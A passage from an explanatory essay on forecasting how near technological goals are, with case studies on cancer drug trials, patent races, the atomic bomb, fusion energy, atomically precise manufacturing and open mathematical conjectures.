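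Blood cancers provide the best evidence that the wait for trial results itself affects how much research is done. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators accept blood cell counts and similar measurements as early signs that a drug works. These measurements, called surrogate endpoints, let a firm finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the link between higher survival and less research, seen in other cancers, was absent. Surrogates save little time when patients die quickly, and among cancers with such short survival, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others. This makes it less likely that blood cancers had more trials simply because they are easier to study.

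Budish and colleagues estimate from this comparison that each extra year of delay reduces research by 7% to 23%. The estimate is plausible, since discounting at 10% would by itself reduce a project's value by 9% for each year of delay. They cannot tell how much of the effect comes from impatience and how much from expiring patents.

The lost research may have shortened many lives. Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, explains how the three economists used this gap to estimate the loss at 1.07 years of life per patient. That comes to 890,000 years for everyone in the US diagnosed in 2003, which they valued at $89 billion. The estimate is rough because it assumes that quicker trials would have improved survival for other cancers as much as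 for blood cancers.

An early measure of success, or surrogate, is useful only if it predicts the real goal. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates by the US drug regulator between 1992 and 2019. About a third were the first use of that surrogate in that type of cancer, and in those cases its link with survival was often weak or absent. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* adds that checking a surrogate takes many trials, which uses up some of the time saved. It also criticizes surrogates for leading firms to test drugs on patients at earlier stages, where the market is larger. Long trials had discouraged that research, however, so the shift is a benefit if the surrogate is sound.

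### Races between rivals

A firm's effort also depends on how close its rivals are. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) study a patent race in which two firms must each complete two steps, and chance affects how long each step takes. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) find the same two results in a longer race.

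To see why, suppose the winner gets $100 million and the loser nothing. Each firm completes its current step at a rate of 20% a year and discounts at 10%. If both have one step left, each firm's position is worth 0.2 × 100 / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or $40 million. We can value the other positions by working backwards from the finish.

| Steps left for the firm | Steps left for its rival | Value of its position ($ million) | Value after completing its step ($ million) | Gain ($ million) |
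|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 29 | 56 | 27 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 | 56 | 100 | 44 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 100 | 60 |

The last column shows how much a firm gains by completing its step, and so how much reason it has to hurry. A leader gains 44 and a follower 24. If the follower catches up at the last step, each gains 60, more than twice what each gains when they are level at the start. This calculation holds each firm's speed fixed, whereas the published models let firms choose it. A firm that falls behind has less reason to spend, and so tends to fall further behind. In some earlier models without technical uncertainty, even a tiny lead made the rival give up at once.

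These predictions apply to fields where everyone can see how many steps remain and who is ahead. If firms don't know how many steps remain, a firm one step from the end may spend as though it were ten steps away.

Real drug companies do not seem to race in this way. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) examined spending on individual research programmes at ten drug companies over more than 17 years. After allowing for changes that affected all the companies, such as new scientific discoveries, they found that a company's spending was only weakly related to its rivals'. A company's programmes also tended to do better when its rivals were making discoveries, probably because companies learned from one another. Several firms can profit from different drugs for one disease, so the result doesn't rule out racing where only one can win. But it is a reason not to assume that competition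 alone makes a field speed up near its goal.

### The fission bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later.

Before Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, hardly anyone knew how near the goal was. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty. He spent years looking for an element that would sustain one. On 21 December 1938, within days of the discovery, he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent no longer seemed worth keeping.

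After the discovery of fission, physicists could use theory to work out roughly what was left to do. A split uranium atom releases two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms if they do not escape first. A chain reaction therefore needs a lump above a certain size, the critical mass. Estimates for natural uranium were in the tens of tonnes, far too heavy for an aircraft. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams for pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. The main remaining task was to separate enough of it from ordinary uranium, and several methods were already known.

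American spending on the atomic bomb rose sharply after a British estimate of how soon one could be made. The first American government grant, in early 1940, was $6,000. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and that the material for one could be ready by the end of 1943. Within months President Roosevelt backed a full programme, which had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945.

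Governments needed to know whether a bomb could be small enough to carry and ready within a few years, and the estimates were right that it could. The specific figures were poor. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, some 80 times what Frisch and Peierls calculated. The committee put the cost of a separation plant at £5 million, or about $20 million, a hundredth of what the Americans eventually spent on several plants and two kinds of bomb. Its date for a bomb was about a year and a half too early.

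German scientists knew the same physics as the Allies and started earlier. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. Germany's belief that a bomb was further off probably mattered, though it also had less money and industry to spare. Fear of a German bomb drove the Allied work at first, as the race models predict. But the work did not slow after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the Allies were close to building one and had spent most of the money, and they were still at war with Japan.

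### Fusion and Lawson's target

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes with four-fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which can remain in the fuel and heat it. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated what a useful reactor would need.

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, rederive his results. Below about 50 million degrees Celsius, the fuel radiates away more energy than the helium nuclei return to it, however dense it is. Above that temperature, the fuel must also be dense enough and hold its heat for long enough. Per unit of volume, the helium nuclei supply heat at a rate of n²·R·E/4, and heat leaks out at a rate of 3·n·T/τ. Ignoring radiation, the fuel keeps itself hot if the first is larger, which means

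n·τ > 12·T / (R·E)

where n is the density of nuclei, τ is the time the heat takes to leak away, T is the temperature, R measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. Multiplying n, T and τ together gives the triple product, the field's usual measure of progress. The table uses values that Wurzel and Hsu compiled for magnetic machines, which hold the fuel in place with magnetic fields. All but the first are tokamaks, which have a ring-shaped chamber.

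| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Improvement rate k since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10^14 | – |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10^16 | 26% |
| 1978 | Alcator A, US | 2.4 × 10^19 | 79% |
| 1984 | Alcator C, US | 1.2 × 10^20 | 27% |
| 1995 | TFTR, US | 7.9 × 10^20 | 17% |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, international | 7.4 × 10^21 | 5% |

From 1969 to 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, or 41% a year, faster than computer processors improved. No tokamak had beaten the 1995 record by 2025. ITER, a huge reactor under construction in France, should exceed it by a factor of nine. That improvement would have taken five or six years at the earlier pace, but it will take 44 on ITER's present schedule. By 1995, fusion experiments had made nearly six of the seven tenfold improvements between ZETA and ITER, and the last one will take longer than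 all the others together.

The triple product is an imperfect measure of how close a machine is to net energy, because a very high temperature cannot make up for a short confinement time (τ). TFTR set its record with unusually hot fuel. JET, a European tokamak in Britain, came closer to net energy in 1997, with a gain (fusion energy released divided by energy used to heat the fuel) of 0.63. JET's later campaigns released more energy in total, 69 megajoules in 2023, but at a gain of only 0.37, because they were designed for longer pulses.

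Laser fusion shows even more clearly how the measure can mislead. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in Livermore, California, lasers crush a capsule of fuel for less than a billionth of a second. A shot in August 2017 had a slightly higher triple product than one in August 2021, yet the gain rose from 0.03 to about 0.7 between them. Most of that increase came in five months. In the later shot, the helium nuclei had begun to heat the fuel faster than it cooled, and the reaction spread. In December 2022 a shot with a gain of 1.5 became the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports a record gain of 4.13 as of April 2025.

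A power plant would need a gain of about 100 with lasers or 20 with magnets, so the best laser result is still short by a factor of 24 and the best magnetic result by a factor of 32. The lasers also draw far more electricity than they deliver as light. SPARC, a smaller tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, was due to reach its main results in 2027, so no magnetic machine was expected to pass breakeven (a gain of one) by the end of 2026. A plant also needs walls that survive the neutrons and a way to make tritium, which is very rare in nature, and the triple product does not measure progress on either.

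### Lack of money or hard physics

In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan that tied the date of a demonstration fusion plant to the budget. The agency expected a plant around 1990 with the largest budget that researchers could usefully spend, and around 2005 with a moderate one. It warned that with the smallest budget considered, there might never be a plant. Spending rose for a few years, then fell, eventually to below the lowest level in the plan. Many fusion researchers conclude that the field was slow because governments spent too little on it.

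Money and politics explain much of fusion's standstill after 1995, because a field can hardly break its records without new machines. In 1986 the US completed a magnetic fusion machine at Livermore that had cost over $350 million, and mothballed it without running it. The TFTR tokamak closed in 1997 after budget cuts. JET started up in 1983, and nobody ran a larger tokamak until Japan did in 2023. Governments first discussed ITER in 1985 but agreed to build it only in 2006.

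They explain the earlier history less well, because American researchers then lacked the right design. In 1969 the main American machine, Princeton's Model C, reached a triple product of 1.0 × 10^14, well below ZETA's twelve years earlier and 1/200 of the Soviet T-3's. Princeton then converted Model C into a tokamak, and by 1971 its triple product had risen nearly 700-fold with much of the same equipment.

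Machines that were funded also fell short. TFTR's planners aimed for breakeven, but its best gain was 0.28. In the early 1980s experimenters found that heating a tokamak more strongly made it lose heat faster, which was unknown when the 1976 plan was written. In 1982 a German team discovered a way to recover some of the loss. NIF cost $3.5 billion, which Congress paid largely because the experiments help to maintain nuclear weapons, an intermediate benefit that tokamaks lack. Livermore planned to reach ignition there by 2012, but the best shots in 2013 returned about 1% of the laser energy. Reaching breakeven took nearly ten more years with the same basic machine. The 1976 plan's dates therefore look too optimistic even for a fully funded programme.

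The effects of money and physics are also hard to separate, because physics determines how much each advance costs. A larger tokamak holds its heat longer, so the surest way to improve the triple product was to build a bigger one. Wurzel and Hsu note that people commonly blame the slowdown near breakeven on the cost of such machines, which for ITER exceeds $25 billion. But the improvement rate was already falling between 1978 and 1984, when American budgets were near their peak, which suggests that progress was getting harder before funding fell. Effort explains little of why some technological domains improve faster than others, but a field can stop for decades if its next step costs billions, brings in no revenue, and makes funders hesitate. Makers of machine tools rarely had this problem, since they could sell each gain in accuracy.

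Several private companies hope to achieve fusion with smaller and cheaper designs. Wurzel and Hsu think this could be quicker, partly because the companies can draw on 65 years of research, though Wurzel runs a website for fusion investors and Hsu has since joined an investment firm. In 2022 one of these companies, Zap Energy, reached a triple product of about 1.2 × 10^18, roughly what tokamaks had reached by 1974. This figure assumes a heat-loss time that the company had not measured directly. Matching ITER's projected triple product would require an increase of about 6,000 times, which would take about 21 years at the pace tokamaks kept up from 1969 to 1995, but the last tenfold increase has been by far the slowest for tokamaks.

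## Early views of nanotechnology and what followed

Unlike fusion researchers, people who hoped for atomically precise manufacturing could not calculate how far they still had to go, because no performance curve tracks it. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a programmable machine that would make almost any stable arrangement of atoms. In the 1990s several well-informed people expected one to be built between about 2000 and 2025. By mid-2026 a leading laboratory had placed 18 carbon atoms in a chosen pattern on a piece of silicon.

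### Feynman's shrinking machines

The physicist Richard Feynman proposed the first route to nanotechnology in a December 1959 lecture at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), published in its magazine as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). He argued that the laws of physics allow people to arrange atoms one by one, provided the result is chemically stable. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) describes the method he imagined. An operator uses a pair of mechanical hands to make a second pair a quarter of the size, along with tools of the same scale. The second pair makes a third, and so on until a pair is small enough to handle atoms.

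Going from a centimetre to a nanometre means shrinking ten million times. After n generations the hands are 4^n times smaller, so

4^n = 10^7, which gives n = 7 / log10(4) = 11.6

and the operator needs twelve generations. The errors must also shrink fourfold each time, or the smaller parts will not fit together. The table below starts with a part one centimetre wide and an error of 10 micrometres, which is good ordinary machining.

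| Generation | Width of the part | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm | 10 micrometres |
| 4 | 39 micrometres | 39 nanometres |
| 8 | 153 nanometres | 0.15 nanometres |
| 12 | 0.6 nanometres | 0.0006 nanometres |

By the eighth generation, the allowed error is about the width of an atom. No tool can shave half an atom off a part, so the last four generations cannot be smaller copies of the earlier ones. The operator would have to use chemistry instead of machining to assemble parts from exact numbers of atoms.

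Even the first eight generations would be hard. A copy is normally less accurate than the machine that made it, and if the error relative to the part's size only doubled each time, it would grow from 0.1% to about 26% in eight generations. Feynman said that the operator would have to stop at every scale to make accurate screws, flat plates and gauges, partly by self-correcting methods like Whitworth's three plates, and he called the programme long and very difficult. The machines would also need redesigning as they shrank, because each step cuts a part's weight 64-fold but its surface area only 16-fold, so parts increasingly stick to one another.

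Nobody has carried out this programme, but the history of machining gives a rough idea of how long it might take. Machining accuracy has improved by an average of 5.4% a year since 1776. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes 26 years and twelve such gains take about 310. At the late twentieth-century rate of 11% a year, twelve would take about 150 years. Toolmakers were not trying to shrink their machines, so a dedicated effort might have gone faster, but Feynman's route still looks like one that advances century by century.

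### Two prizes as a test of nearness

Feynman also offered two $1,000 prizes. One was for a working electric motor that would fit inside a cube a sixty-fourth of an inch (0.4 mm) on a side. The other was for shrinking a page of a book 25,000 times in each direction, so that it could be read only with an electron microscope. He did not expect either prize to go unclaimed for long.

The engineer William McLellan won the first prize in November 1960. He built the motor by hand with tweezers, a microscope and other ordinary tools. This disappointed Feynman, who had hoped someone would invent a new technique. No one won the second prize until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, used an electron beam to write the opening page of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

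Feynman, one of the century's best physicists, set two targets that he thought were near. The motor took eleven months and the tiny page took 26 years. He misjudged the motor too, because a patient craftsman could already build it. The page could probably have been made sooner. Laboratories had been drawing fine patterns with electron beams since the 1960s, and Newman already had a suitable machine when he heard about the prize. For some of those 26 years, the goal may have been within reach without anyone trying for it, because the $1,000 prize was small and there was no market for books printed too small to read.

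### Drexler's route through molecules

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting with molecules and building upwards. He argued that people who could design proteins could use them to make machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. Living cells already contain something similar, a molecular machine called the ribosome, which joins small molecules called amino acids into a chain that then folds into a protein. According to Works in Progress, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while laboratory equipment is 300 times slower, taking two and a half minutes to add each one.

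The route has roughly four stages:

1. Chemists learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. They use these proteins as parts that assemble themselves, in water, into simple machines.
3. The machines hold reactive molecules in position to build a second generation from stiffer materials, which can work without water.
4. Later generations build better machines, including copies of themselves and eventually general-purpose assemblers.

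Machines that copy themselves would make the products plentiful. If each machine could copy itself in a day, one machine would become about 10^21 machines in seventy days. This arithmetic helps explain why Drexler expected the last stage to be sudden, but it does not indicate how long it would take to get the first such machine.

Drexler set out the idea for the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which calculates how molecular gears, bearings and motors would perform. He didn't think chip makers would arrive at molecular machines by shrinking their products. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, compares this approach to making wristwatches with bulldozers. Chemists can already make small, exact molecules, and their problem is to build bigger things out of them.

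Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build proteins, but not that other machines could build gears out of diamond in a vacuum. Works in Progress, which is enthusiastic about the technology, similarly notes that birds showed flight was possible, but aeroplanes work differently, and machines with flapping wings are still much less capable.

### Forecasts of an assembler

The 1991 book says that no one knows when nanotechnology will arrive, since the laws of nature show what a machine could do but not how long people will take to build it. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes Al Gore, then a senator, asking Drexler about the timing at a Senate hearing. According to Ed Regis's book *Nano* (1995), Gore asked what Drexler would expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support that biotechnology had received. Drexler said that he could not calculate the progress of a research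 programme, but that major, large-scale applications within fifteen years would not surprise him.

In 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked five researchers what year the first assembler would be built. Their answers averaged 2011. Drexler chose 2015. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who later became Drexler's best-known critic, gave the earliest date, 2000. In 2001 Smalley wrote that Drexler's molecular robots would never arrive.

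| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Within 50 years, as one reviewer read him | Open until 2036 |
| 1992 | Drexler | Large-scale use by about 2007, given strong funding | Wrong, but the funding never came |
| 1995 | Five researchers | 2000 to 2025 | All five wrong |
| 2001 | Smalley | Never | Not refuted |

The first row is uncertain because sources describe Drexler's estimate differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed *Engines of Creation*, took the estimate to be under fifty years and agreed with it. The writer Peter McCluskey remembers the same book as predicting assemblers in thirty years, which would make the prediction wrong by 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) gives only "a few decades".

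Every forecast whose date has passed was too early. Critics have been more accurate, but most gave no date. A reviewer for the *New York Times* wrote in 1986 that the technology would take a long time, which was correct but could have meant forty years or four hundred. Smalley's two answers, six years apart, suggest that eminence in chemistry was little help in forecasting. He may have had a much simpler device in mind the first time, since nobody had agreed on what would count as an assembler.

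### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* summarises two arguments that Smalley made. The first, "fat fingers", is that an assembler would have to control every atom around the place where a bond forms, but its fingers are also made of atoms, so not enough fingers would fit in a space about a nanometre wide. The second, "sticky fingers", is that an atom that bonds to the finger holding it may not detach.

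Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers to pick up single atoms. His example was the ribosome, which brings whole reactive molecules together in the right position so that ordinary chemistry forms the bond. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that this rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to build with. Drexler pointed out that many chemical reactions need no water.

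By then, Smalley and Drexler's underlying disagreement was about whether anyone could find a set of reactions that work in dry conditions, on many kinds of structure, with very few mistakes. Smalley had given no reason why such reactions could not exist, and Drexler had not demonstrated any. Only experiments could settle the question, and hardly anyone was doing them.

Politics made the argument more bitter. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley feared for government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in April 2000 that the technology could be abused. This account of Smalley's motives comes from his opponent's side and has no bearing on the chemistry.

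In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council accepted that one could calculate in theory what such manufacturing systems might do, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict their error rates, their speed, the range of reactions they could use or the best research path towards them. It recommended funding researchers who could tie the theory to experimental demonstrations. Drexler's newsletter article *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024) describes these recommendations as favourable and as contrary to the federal science politics of the day. The committee did favour experiments, but it did not know how far off such systems were.

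### Successes that brought the assembler little closer

The most famous picture in nanotechnology comes from a 1989 experiment in which Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". They pushed the atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface by measuring the tiny electric current between the surface and a sharp needle. The work took 22 hours at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

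The process that made the pattern lacked most of what an assembler needs, though the result looked like an assembler's first product. *Unbounding the Future* explains that the pattern would vanish at room temperature because no stable chemical bonds held it together. The atoms also lay flat on a surface, and people had moved each one. Placing the 35 atoms took 22 hours, or about 38 minutes per atom. At that rate, a microgram of carbon, a barely visible speck containing about 5 × 10^16 atoms, would take 3.6 trillion years to assemble. Making it in a day would require a process about 10^15 times faster.

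Michael Roukes, a physicist at Caltech, warned in the Scientific American article *Plenty of Room Indeed* that being able to move atoms around a prepared surface does not mean being able to build complex structures at will. As a structure grows, its bonds affect one another in ways researchers do not yet understand. He thought forecasts should be modest.

New materials were a second kind of success. President Clinton quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. According to Works in Progress, an early planning document also described building large structures atom by atom, but the initiative then defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. That definition includes fine powders for coatings. The initiative has spent a little over $45 billion since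 2001, by the highest estimate in *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s*.

The essay makes a good case that nanoscale research produced useful results, including the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells and quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres wide that give some television screens their colours. But chemists make these by setting conditions under which molecules arrange themselves, not by using a machine to place each piece. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that examined the risks of atomically precise manufacturing, likewise treats nanomaterials and microscope work as nanotechnology but not as this kind of manufacturing. Anyone who judged progress towards an assembler by the field's budgets, papers and products would have thought it was rapid.

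Computer chips are even more misleading, because their features were shrinking towards the size of atoms. In *Unbounding the Future*, Patrick Arnett of IBM extends the trend and reaches the atomic scale in about 2020. A 1993 forecast in *Wired*, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, has devices shrinking to molecular dimensions around 2015. In 2022 a transistor still contained tens of thousands of atoms, according to Works in Progress. Even a ten-atom transistor would not have been a step towards an assembler if manufacturers had made it as they do now, by depositing and etching away material in bulk. Taniguchi's chart of machining accuracy has the same limitation.

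### Why the original goal attracted so little work

Assemblers might not have received the money even if the field had not been redefined, though Drexler's supporters often blame the redefinition for diverting it. The money did go elsewhere. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* stated that no government-funded research of the time was going into assemblers. It added that the inventors of the tunnelling microscope had never heard of Drexler and only wanted to understand surfaces. But most chemists and physicists thought assemblers unpromising before the initiative began. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that there was no more enthusiasm for the idea than at the start, and perhaps less.

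Very few people have worked on the goal directly. Ben Snodin, who has a doctorate in a relevant science and spent about nine months studying the subject, guessed in 2022 that $10 million to $100 million a year went to research well aimed at it, or between 0.5% and 5% of the US initiative's yearly budget. He thought most of this research money paid for microscope work at two organisations, and he did not consider that work the most promising approach.

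The lack of an intermediate payoff explains much of this neglect. Unlike a gain in machining accuracy, a slightly better way of placing a few atoms had no buyers. Snodin sees few commercial uses for the first steps, however valuable the later ones might be. McCluskey adds that investors might wait ten to twenty years and then fail to keep the profits, because the first assemblers would mainly help people, including rivals, make better ones. At a discount rate of 10%, a fifteen-year wait alone removes three-quarters of the profits' present value. Zyvex, a Texas company founded in the 1990s to build Drexler's assembler, went on to sell microscope tools and materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes.

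A government could have funded the work instead. McCluskey once believed that the US would have developed the technology if it had feared that an enemy was developing it. He has since concluded that Drexler's forecast depended on a government that could run something like the Manhattan Project, which the US could no longer do by the 1970s. His argument assumes that money and good management would have been enough, which is doubtful. The builders of the fission bomb knew roughly which few tasks remained, but nobody could have drawn up such a short list for an assembler.

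The history of protein design suggests that the work was also hard. Protein design was the first stage of Drexler's route, and unlike the later stages it had obvious medical uses and many capable researchers. Yet Drexler himself calls the progress in the forty years after his 1981 paper disappointing. If the best-supported stage took that long, better funding for the rest would hardly have produced an assembler by 2007. Difficulty is therefore the best explanation for why the early forecasts failed. The missing payoff explains why the field stayed small, and as a result nobody knows how fast a large effort would go.

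### Hanson's estimate

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) guessed that nanotechnology had come about 10% to 30% of the way to its goal in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. This is a fractional-progress estimate, a judgement of how much of the way to a goal a field has covered in a given period. Hanson had been asking AI researchers for similar judgements about their own fields.

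If a field covers a fraction f of the way in t years and keeps the same pace, the time left is t·(1 − f)/f. After 27 years, that leaves 243 years if the field has come 10% of the way, 108 if 20% and 63 if 30%. Hanson's figure of one to three centuries is therefore somewhat longer than his fractions imply.

The fractions are also hard to check because they depend on what one counts. In 2013, the speed of placing atoms still had to increase by fifteen orders of magnitude, so the field had covered almost none of the distance by that measure. It had covered much more if progress is measured by how well people understood proteins. Hanson presented his figure as a guess and asked for guesses from people with more expertise.

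Drexler's argument about what is possible is stronger. Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. But calculations of what physical law allows are consistent with almost any rate of progress. Technology could improve at today's rate for a few more centuries before it reaches those limits, or grow ten times more slowly for millennia. As Hanson puts it, "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance". He found no argument in Drexler's work for a sudden arrival, except that a finished assembler could do many things quickly.

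One reader replied that the estimate was reasonable if human minds did all the work, but that capable machine intelligence could speed it up. This is a fair objection to any forecast that assumes the past pace will continue. Progress can also come in bursts, as it did in electronic components, so 27 years of slow progress are only weak evidence about the pace over the same period ahead.

Snodin guessed that the field had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years, which at a constant pace would leave another 315 years. But his median date was 2110, then 88 years away, because he allowed for a larger effort and for help from AI. That date assumed that the technology is possible at all, and he put the chance of that at 20% to 70%. He knew of Hanson's estimate, so his own is not independent of it.

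Snodin's total estimate of the chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 was 4% to 5%. About 3 percentage points came from multiplying a 16% chance of AI that transforms the economy by then, a 50% chance that the technology is possible, and a 40% chance that such AI would deliver it in time. Raising the 16% to 60% would increase this part of the estimate to 12%. Snodin called his numbers made up and unstable, but the calculation shows that his nanotechnology forecast depended largely on his expectations for AI.

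### Atom placement in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results with microscopes come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa supported by the Canadian government and a banknote printer. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have promoted Drexler's ideas for decades. In an ordinary tunnelling microscope, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged, which makes chemistry with it unreliable. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the usual setup. They stood identical tall molecules on a silicon surface and brought a flat silicon chip close to them, so that each molecule acted as both a needle of known shape and a tool. They used these molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

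Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then added atoms. Each of their tools carries two carbon atoms on a germanium atom, under a protective cap of iodine. They work at 4 degrees above absolute zero, in four steps:

1. Strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating with a pulse of voltage, which leaves two reactive spots.
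2. Knock the iodine off a tool to expose its carbon pair.
3. Switch off the voltage, line the tool up with the spots, and bring the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond forms.
4. Pull back, so that the carbon pair breaks away from the tool and stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team repeated it nine times to draw an X from 18 carbon atoms. They also placed a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four atoms, and built two of these chains side by side. The four transfers in that structure had success rates of 84% to 97%, which gives a 70% chance of completing all four without a mistake.

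These results weaken Smalley's arguments as general objections. The tool releases its carbon, even though calculations give nearly equal strengths for the bond that should break and the one that should hold. One tool is also enough to guide the reaction if the experimenters prepare the site first. Without this preparation, on bare silicon, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, placed carbon in only 54% of attempts. When they redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing its germanium atom with carbon, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of liquid nitrogen. The true failure rate could still be about 2%.

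Current techniques are still far from an assembler. If each transfer succeeds 93% of the time, a structure that needs a thousand transfers has practically no chance of being free of errors. For even odds, the failure rate would have to be about a hundred times lower, or about a hundred thousand times lower for a million transfers. Repairs could relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms. But each tool works only once, the researchers have handled just a few elements, and they still build under a microscope. Drexler and his co-authors named forming stable bonds in precise patterns as the next big challenge in 1991, and Cowie and colleagues wrote in 2026 that complete control over placement and bonding "remains a central challenge".

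Automation should at least make the experiments faster. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Another approach, DNA origami, folds strands of DNA into chosen shapes, and some researchers hope to use these shapes as scaffolding for a molecular printer. Dam's *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (2026) lists stability, scale and manufacturing among the remaining obstacles for DNA origami.

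The largest change has been in protein design. AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into, and related systems can propose chains that fold into a requested shape. Drexler claims in his 2024 newsletter that this has "unblocked" the path he described in 1981. He is right about the first stage of that path, and the change came faster than a straight-line extrapolation from the previous forty years would have predicted.

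He writes that the chain of developments still to come "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck in each generation and AI to set the pace. AI could plausibly set the pace of design, but somebody must also make and test each generation, and a good design does not guarantee a way to build it. The 1993 *Wired* article *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole* reported that simulated molecular bearings and gears would work if someone could push the atoms into place. Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) describes new software from Drexler for designing such machines. One example it gives, a gear, still exists only in simulation because chemists have no way to make it.

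## Open problems in mathematics, where the distance is hidden

Mathematical conjectures are a cleaner test than assemblers of whether people can tell how close they are to a goal. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and usually know when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled. They rarely need expensive equipment, so lack of money explains less of the wait. But partial results may not show how much work is left.

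The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians gradually proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that a research version of the company's AI model, Claude, had raised this minimum to 67.2%.

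Even a result for 100% of the zeros, rather than two-thirds, would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros leave the percentage unchanged. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from them to the hypothesis, and the magazine judged the problem no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude.

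### How long conjectures stay open

P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2010 the magazine New Scientist estimated a roughly 50% chance that somebody would settle it by 2024, based on how long 18 other problems had taken to solve. A reader objected that leaving out unsolved problems makes the waits look too short.

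Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied how long conjectures stay open, using Wikipedia's list of about 160. Of the 144 they could date, 60 had been settled by January 2012. They simulated lists of conjectures with different patterns of waiting times and compared them with the real one. The simplest pattern that matched well was a constant 1% chance per year that an open conjecture would be settled.

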